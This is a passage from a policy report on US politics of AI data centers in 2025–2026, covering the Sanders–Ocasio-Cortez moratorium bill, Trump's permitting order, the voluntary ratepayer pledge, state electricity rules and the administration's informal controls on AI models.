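Data centers were also an issue in larger races. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, defeated Senator Jon Husted of Ohio after calling him "the face of data centers." In Texas, Democrats won a Senate seat and the governorship. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, notes that James Talarico, the new senator, had called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, worth a projected $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, the next governor, had demanded a moratorium until the legislature could meet. Voters had many other reasons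 to choose these candidates, and nobody can say how many votes the data center issue brought in.

Power the Future warned in April that the issue would help Democrats in conservative areas, and it was probably right. But benefiting from the grievance does not mean Democrats created it. Some Republicans took up the same complaint.

### Conservatives on both sides

Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* collects remarks from April to June 2026. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, has an interest in showing its opponents divided. The collection mostly quotes short clips and groups very different complaints together. For example, it lists the investor Chamath Palihapitiya among the critics for saying that AI had not raised large companies' profit margins, which is a doubt about returns rather than an objection to data centers.

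Terry Schilling, president of the socially conservative American Principles Project, came closest to the bill's sponsors in his position on construction. He said on Steve Bannon's *War Room* in April that data centers would raise energy and water costs and lower land values. "We have to stop this all over the country," he said. The podcaster Candace Owens urged listeners to "cause an uproar" over projects near them.

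Tucker Carlson and Matt Walsh were more worried about what AI would do to society. Carlson criticized Trump for encouraging surveillance and the data centers that would support it. Walsh, a host at The Daily Wire, answered the China argument. If AI impoverished millions of people and gave officials and technology companies enormous surveillance powers, he asked, "then what good is it to win the race?" Sanders has said much the same. In these remarks, however, neither Carlson nor Walsh proposed a law to halt construction.

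Bannon, a former Trump adviser, wants the government to regulate AI itself. He and more than 60 other Trump allies signed an open letter calling for government security testing and approval of AI models. That is close to the pre-release approval that The Dossier calls censorship, and the signatories would hardly trust a Democratic administration with that power.

On the other side, Ben Shapiro, also of The Daily Wire, blamed high energy prices on regulation in Democratic states and said that almonds use far more water than data centers. Dan Bongino, a podcaster and former deputy director of the FBI, called environmental criticism of data centers "an op." He said "we don't have a choice" because China would otherwise use its own data centers to hack American banks and water plants.

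In June, Glenn Beck, the founder of The Blaze, told his audience, "If you are just against the data centers, I can't help you," and warned of grandchildren living under a Chinese AI. Media Matters notes that he also signed at least one open letter calling for limits on AI development. These positions are consistent because someone who fears both China and uncontrolled AI can want America to have the most compute and also want strict rules on how companies use it.

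Two Republican senators have turned such concerns into legislation. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the effort in July 2025 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Her main concerns have been children and artists rather than construction. Josh Hawley has gone further, calling for a moratorium and introducing bills to keep data centers from raising household electricity costs, test advanced AI for dangers and keep minors away from AI companions.

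None of these conservatives is known to support the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill, which had no Republican sponsor at the end of August. Its other provisions help explain why. A Republican who shared Schilling's wish to stop construction, Bannon's support for approving AI models and Hawley's concern about electricity bills would still have to accept a climate test, union agreements on every site and a law to share technology companies' wealth.

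## The Trump administration's policy of building faster

Republicans who reject the moratorium bill can point to the Trump administration's alternative, which is for companies to build AI data centers as quickly as possible, pay for their own electricity and follow one light set of national rules on AI. The administration has pursued this mostly through executive orders, voluntary agreements and recommendations to Congress. Much of the program therefore depends on the cooperation of companies and states, and a later president could undo the orders.

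### Permits, money and land

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which contains more than 90 federal actions, according to Sidley's *White House AI Action Plan Signals Environmental Regulation Reform for Data Centers*. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) summarizes the plan's three parts as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The plan states that environmental permitting makes it "almost impossible" to build fast enough, in a passage quoted by the law firm Mitchell Williams.

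The plan has no legal force, but Trump signed an order the same day that acted on its permitting ideas. The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. That threshold is five times the size at which the moratorium bill's equipment test begins.

A data center, or a project that supplies one, qualifies for help if its developer has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Every data center that fits the order's definition exceeds 100 megawatts, so all of them qualify. The other three criteria matter for the projects that supply them, such as chip factories, gas pipelines, transmission lines, and gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants. The order does not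 name wind or solar farms.

The order shortens several environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, including many permits and loans, and a full study can take years. A categorical exclusion lets agencies skip the study for a type of action that normally has no significant effect. The order directs agencies to find existing exclusions that could cover data centers and to write new ones. It also creates a presumption that federal funding of less than half a project's cost does not trigger the act, so a developer could probably borrow $4.9 billion from the government for a $10 billion data center without a study of the loan's environmental effects.

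Other reviews would cover many projects at once. Wildlife agencies would use a single consultation to assess the risk to endangered species from ten years of routine construction projects. The Army would consider a standard nationwide permit for data centers that affect streams and wetlands, so that fewer developers would have to apply for individual permits. Large projects could also join FAST-41, a federal program that publishes a timetable for each project's permits so that the public can see which agencies fall behind.

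The order directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer suitable federal sites and lets the Pentagon lease space on military bases. It also revoked President Biden's order of January 2025, which had offered federal land for AI data centers but required developers to bring clean power.

The order also promises financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. This support ought to bother free-market critics. Reason praised the moratorium bill for banning subsidies, and on that point the bill is closer to the magazine's principles than the order is.

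The order has produced little that the public can see. The day after Trump signed it, the Energy Department named four of its sites for data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A year later, in a press release on the administration's record, the EPA (2026) listed a web page on air permits, a map showing which agency issues each permit, and a tool for finding polluted land that developers could reuse. It named no data center approved or built under the order.

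Large data centers take more than a year to build, so it is early to judge the effect of Trump's permitting order. But the order was unlikely to affect most projects, because federal environmental studies apply mainly to projects that use federal land or money or need a federal permit. Many data centers on private land need only state and local approval. Colossus 2 and Hyperion, two of the largest American sites, are not on federal land. The building boom that the moratorium bill would stop is therefore due much more to private investment than to the order.

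### The pledge to pay for power

The administration became more concerned about electricity bills as opposition grew, a change that policy analysts Klaus and MacCarthy describe in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (2026). Less than six months before the pledge, the energy secretary sent federal regulators a 16-page directive on connecting data centers to the grid faster, and it did not contain the word "ratepayer".

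On 4 March 2026, seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agreed to build, bring or buy the new power their data centers need and to pay for the lines that deliver it. They would pay for this equipment whether or not they used the electricity. They also promised to hire locally and, where possible, to make backup generators available during shortages.

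The promise to pay for unused power matters because a utility may spend decades recovering the cost of a plant. If a data center closed after five years, the utility's other customers might have to pay the remaining cost. Klaus and MacCarthy cite an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that as much as half of the large data center capacity announced for 2026 might never be built.

Conservatives have used the pledge to answer Sanders. Townhall's *How Bernie Sanders Wins the AI Race* cites it as proof that Trump can both promote AI and protect families. Daniel Turner of Power the Future, which called opposition to data centers manufactured, said the pledge would protect families from "skyrocketing electricity bills." His praise makes sense only if data centers could raise those bills, which is one of the opponents' main complaints.

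The pledge is not binding. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) states that the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not raise household costs. But neither the proclamation nor the pledge sets a penalty, appoints an auditor or gives customers a way to complain. The companies are to negotiate special electricity rates "voluntarily." Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance welcomed this flexibility, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

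Trump expanded the pledge on 23 July. ABC News' *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the total at 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* web page later listed more than 300 organizations and claimed they deliver about 80 percent of the power that American homes and businesses use. Adding utilities helped because a technology company cannot set its neighbors' electricity rates. But state regulators approve many of those rates, and a governor's signature does not bind the regulators.

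There is little evidence so far that the pledge has changed anyone's bill. In July, Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* found that the White House had taken credit for several deals between utilities and technology companies that all predated the pledge. In one, the Michigan utility DTE forecast that its contract with Google would bring customers $1.7 billion in benefits over 20 years. That averages $85 million a year, about a sixth of the $500 million rate increase DTE requested this year. Across the country, utilities had asked regulators for $18.6 billion in rate increases by July.

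Those requests do not show that any company broke its promise, because utilities also raise rates to repair storm damage, replace old lines and buy fuel. Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Latitude Media that the cost of serving data centers is hard to separate from the cost of serving everyone else. Customers would therefore find it hard to tell whether a company had kept its promise.

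Trump and his adviser David Sacks went further than the pledge, predicting that bills would fall because data centers would sell spare power back to the grid. This could happen if companies built more capacity than they used. But they would have little to sell on the hottest and coldest days, when power costs most, unless they switched off some of their computers.

### Turning the pledge into rules

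States have done more than the White House to make data centers pay for the power infrastructure they need. In November 2025, Virginia's regulators created a separate rate class for customers that need 25 megawatts or more. These customers must sign contracts of at least 14 years and pay at least 85 percent of their contracted costs for power lines and 60 percent for generation, even if they use less. If a company reserved generation that cost $100 million a year and used none, it would still owe $60 million. The utility would have to sell the power elsewhere or recover the other $40 million from someone else, so even this rule is weaker than the pledge to pay the full cost. Ohio requires large customers to reimburse their utility for everything it builds to serve them.

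Free-market writers see state regulation as the obstacle. R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier* argues that many utilities recover their costs by spreading them across all customers, so a company that wants to pay its own way has to work within a system designed to share costs. R Street is more cautious about the pledge than the administration is. It expects prices to rise even without new data centers and warns that there is "no magic wand" for protecting ratepayers.

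Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, and Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced a House bill based on the pledge. It would require state regulators only to consider a way to make data centers pay. The House passed it on 16 September (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" changes that states were already making, and did not expect the Senate to pass it before the midterms. Like the moratorium bill, it will lapse in early January if the Senate does not pass it.

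A more forceful proposal concerns PJM, the grid whose auctions have raised bills across the mid-Atlantic. In January, the White House and the region's governors agreed on a plan for more than $15 billion of new power plants, with data centers paying for those built for them. In August, PJM asked federal regulators to approve a further change. From June 2027, new customers of 50 megawatts or more that did not bring their own capacity would have to cut their power use when the grid was under strain, according to *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026), written for the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group.

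PJM would also leave those customers out when it calculated how much capacity to buy at auction. If a 500-megawatt data center will switch off during a heat wave, PJM doesn't need to pay for another 500 megawatts of power plants to serve it then, and the auction price should be lower for everyone. The plan would let the data center collect compensation for switching off, but PJM noted that companies that signed the pledge must waive it. The pledge could therefore save other customers money if the companies honor it.

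Even a pledge that worked perfectly would not end the opposition. In the Gallup poll that found seven in ten Americans opposed to local data centers, half of the opponents cited the effect on resources and only 15 percent cited energy costs. Klaus and MacCarthy conclude that solving the cost problem is unlikely to turn opponents into supporters. Their publisher, Brookings, receives money from four of the pledge's original signatories.

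### Can Washington overrule a town?

The administration wants federal law to replace many state laws on AI, which raises the question of whether it would also override a local moratorium. Trump signed an order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money, including broadband grants, from states whose laws the administration opposes. It also directed officials to draft a national law for Congress.

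The order exempted state data center laws from that draft law. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* quotes the exception, which covers "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms." Because the exception leaves out general permitting reforms, the law could still end a one-year moratorium without mentioning data centers, for example by giving every local authority 90 days to decide on any large construction project.

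The administration sent its recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026, five days before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill. eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy* quotes the central request, that Congress replace burdensome state AI laws with one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones." The framework also covers child safety, free speech, workers and electricity costs. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) note in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that it is nonbinding. *Trump Admin Releases National AI Framework on March 20, 2026* reports that it would leave zoning to the states.

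Neither document would therefore stop a town from refusing a data center. Together, they come close to Cato's position that AI policy is mostly a federal matter and construction is mostly a local one. The task force could still sue over a statewide moratorium, but it would have to show that the moratorium violated federal law. It might argue that New York is obstructing interstate commerce, though courts usually reject that claim when a state treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike.

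Federal land may offer a way around local opposition. A town has limited power over a military base, so a company that leased space there might be able to build despite a local ban. But the company would still need power and water, which a local utility might have to supply.

Trump has relied mostly on persuasion. Nine days after New York's governor ordered the first statewide pause, Trump expanded the pledge and told the governors and executives present, "You have to convince your community." He added, "You can't fight it," and said that if they refused the money, someone else would take it. The EPA's announcement described the pledge more gently, as protection for communities that "choose to welcome" data centers.

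Trump did not persuade even all of his allies. Texas governor Greg Abbott signed the pledge in July, but a month later he halted approvals of data centers' grid connections. His decision is evidence that a pause is not a purely left-wing policy, though unlike the moratorium bill, his pause covers only one state and ends with an audit.

### The answer to Sanders

Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's chief AI adviser, criticized Sanders's call for a moratorium before there was a bill. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, he warned of a "fit of pessimism" about AI and cited the call as an example, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). At the signing of the pledge in March, he called it "a much better approach to affordability" than the "total ban" that Sanders wanted. He said a ban would halt a construction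 boom that was raising blue-collar wages.

Sacks was right that a halt would cost construction workers their jobs. But he compared the pledge with the moratorium only on affordability, which was not Sanders's main reason for wanting a halt. A company that paid all its electricity costs could still build an AI system that nobody could control.

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum gave the administration's bluntest answer when he warned of a "surrender flag" to China, a warning Fetterman endorsed (Daly, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*). Trump's order directs the Interior Department, among others, to offer land for data centers, so Burgum was also defending a policy he helps carry out. Like most versions of the China argument, the slogan leaves out the bill's export ban.

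Daly's report also quoted Trump as saying that data center companies "need some PR help" because people expect them to raise electricity prices. He said this at the pledge signing, three weeks before the bill existed. The remark suggests that he saw the opposition largely as a public relations problem. Sanders replied that voters needed more than voluntary assurances.

David Sacks left his post as White House AI adviser the day after the bill's launch. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that he had reached the 130-day limit on the temporary post and would help lead the president's council of science advisers. In that role, he continued to warn about Chinese competition. In June he told Fox Business that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China." In July, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of coding ability,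 he called the result "concerning," according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

Sacks was measuring the lead in finished models, which is much smaller than the American lead in chips. If his estimate is right, a one-year halt might cause the United States to lose first place in some tasks despite having far more compute. But Chinese developers have stayed close with far fewer chips, which suggests that the number of data centers a country has is only one factor in who leads.

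Reason argued that the moratorium bill contradicts the White House framework and that Trump would veto it. The contradiction is clearest on regulation. The framework warns Congress against vague standards and would rely on existing agencies, while the bill would require federal approval of AI products without defining "safe" or "effective." But both call for protecting households from higher electricity bills. They also do not conflict in law, because the framework is only advice to Congress.

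Trump would very likely veto the bill, as predicted, because signing it would mean abandoning his policy of building faster. But the bill may never reach him. Even with a Democratic majority from January, its Senate sponsors would normally need 60 votes to end debate. Democrats would have a better chance of getting a narrower measure past Trump if they attached it to a spending bill he needed.

### The administration's own controls on AI

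The administration generally opposes government approval of AI, but it has taken several steps toward it. The earliest was an order on "woke" AI, which Trump signed the same day as the permitting order, as Mondaq's *Federal Action to Fuel Data Center Boom* notes. The order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The Action Plan used the phrase "objective truth" for the same aim. If a company does not comply, an agency can cancel its contract and charge it the cost of removing the model.

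This order is narrower than pre-release approval, because a company can refuse the terms and still sell to everyone else. Governments also have more freedom to choose what they buy than to control what others may read. But the order requires officials to judge political content, which The Dossier feared the moratorium bill would lead to. A company that trains one model for all its customers might change the model's answers for everybody to keep a federal contract. The order reduces that pressure somewhat, because companies can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions they give their models.

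In June 2026 Trump signed an order on early government access to new AI models. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* describes the order as a voluntary framework for sharing certain advanced models. Officials could receive a model up to 30 days before its release, and the order states that it is not meant to require a license. The following week, Sacks said an "FDA for AI" could cause America to lose its lead over China.

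On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, showing that the government could keep a model off the market without a licensing law. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October, the law and national security publication Lawfare described the result as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

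The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Six companies signed it with Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary and does not give the government formal power to approve models.

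| Measure | Who it covers | What it examines | If a company refuses or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval condition in the moratorium bill | Makers of any AI product, once Congress passes a further law | Safety, effectiveness, well-being, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity" | It cannot release the product |
| "Woke" AI order, July 2025 | Sellers of language models to federal agencies | Truthfulness and political neutrality | It can lose the contract |
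| Early-access order, June 2026 | Developers of top models that volunteer | New models before release | The order sets no licensing penalty |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Anthropic | Two advanced models | It had to withdraw them for 19 days |
| Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Safety teams and internal controls | The accord is voluntary |

The moratorium bill's condition is much stricter on paper than anything the administration has adopted, but the gap is smaller in practice for the few companies that build the most advanced models. Although the order called early access voluntary, after Anthropic had to withdraw two models, any competitor that wanted to avoid the same treatment had a good reason to give officials that access.

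The administration can fairly reply that an emergency power over a few dangerous models is easier to justify than a permanent review of all AI. But a power used case by case has the same faults The Dossier found in the bill, because a company that receives an informal request has no written standard, deadline or right of appeal.

In early June, Sacks himself argued against government ownership of AI companies, warning that a government-controlled AI could "enforce ideological conformity" and that conservatives would be among its targets, according to Fortune (2026). Ownership would give officials far more control than a review before release. Still, six days after Fortune published his warning, the Commerce Department, under a president he supports, acted against Anthropic.

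Critics who oppose pre-release approval because officials might abuse it have the same reason to want clear limits on these powers, and publishing the tests would be a start. The Information reported in November that the administration would not release details of how its testing framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without those details, outsiders cannot check whether reviewers are testing a model's ability to break into a power company or its answers about the president.
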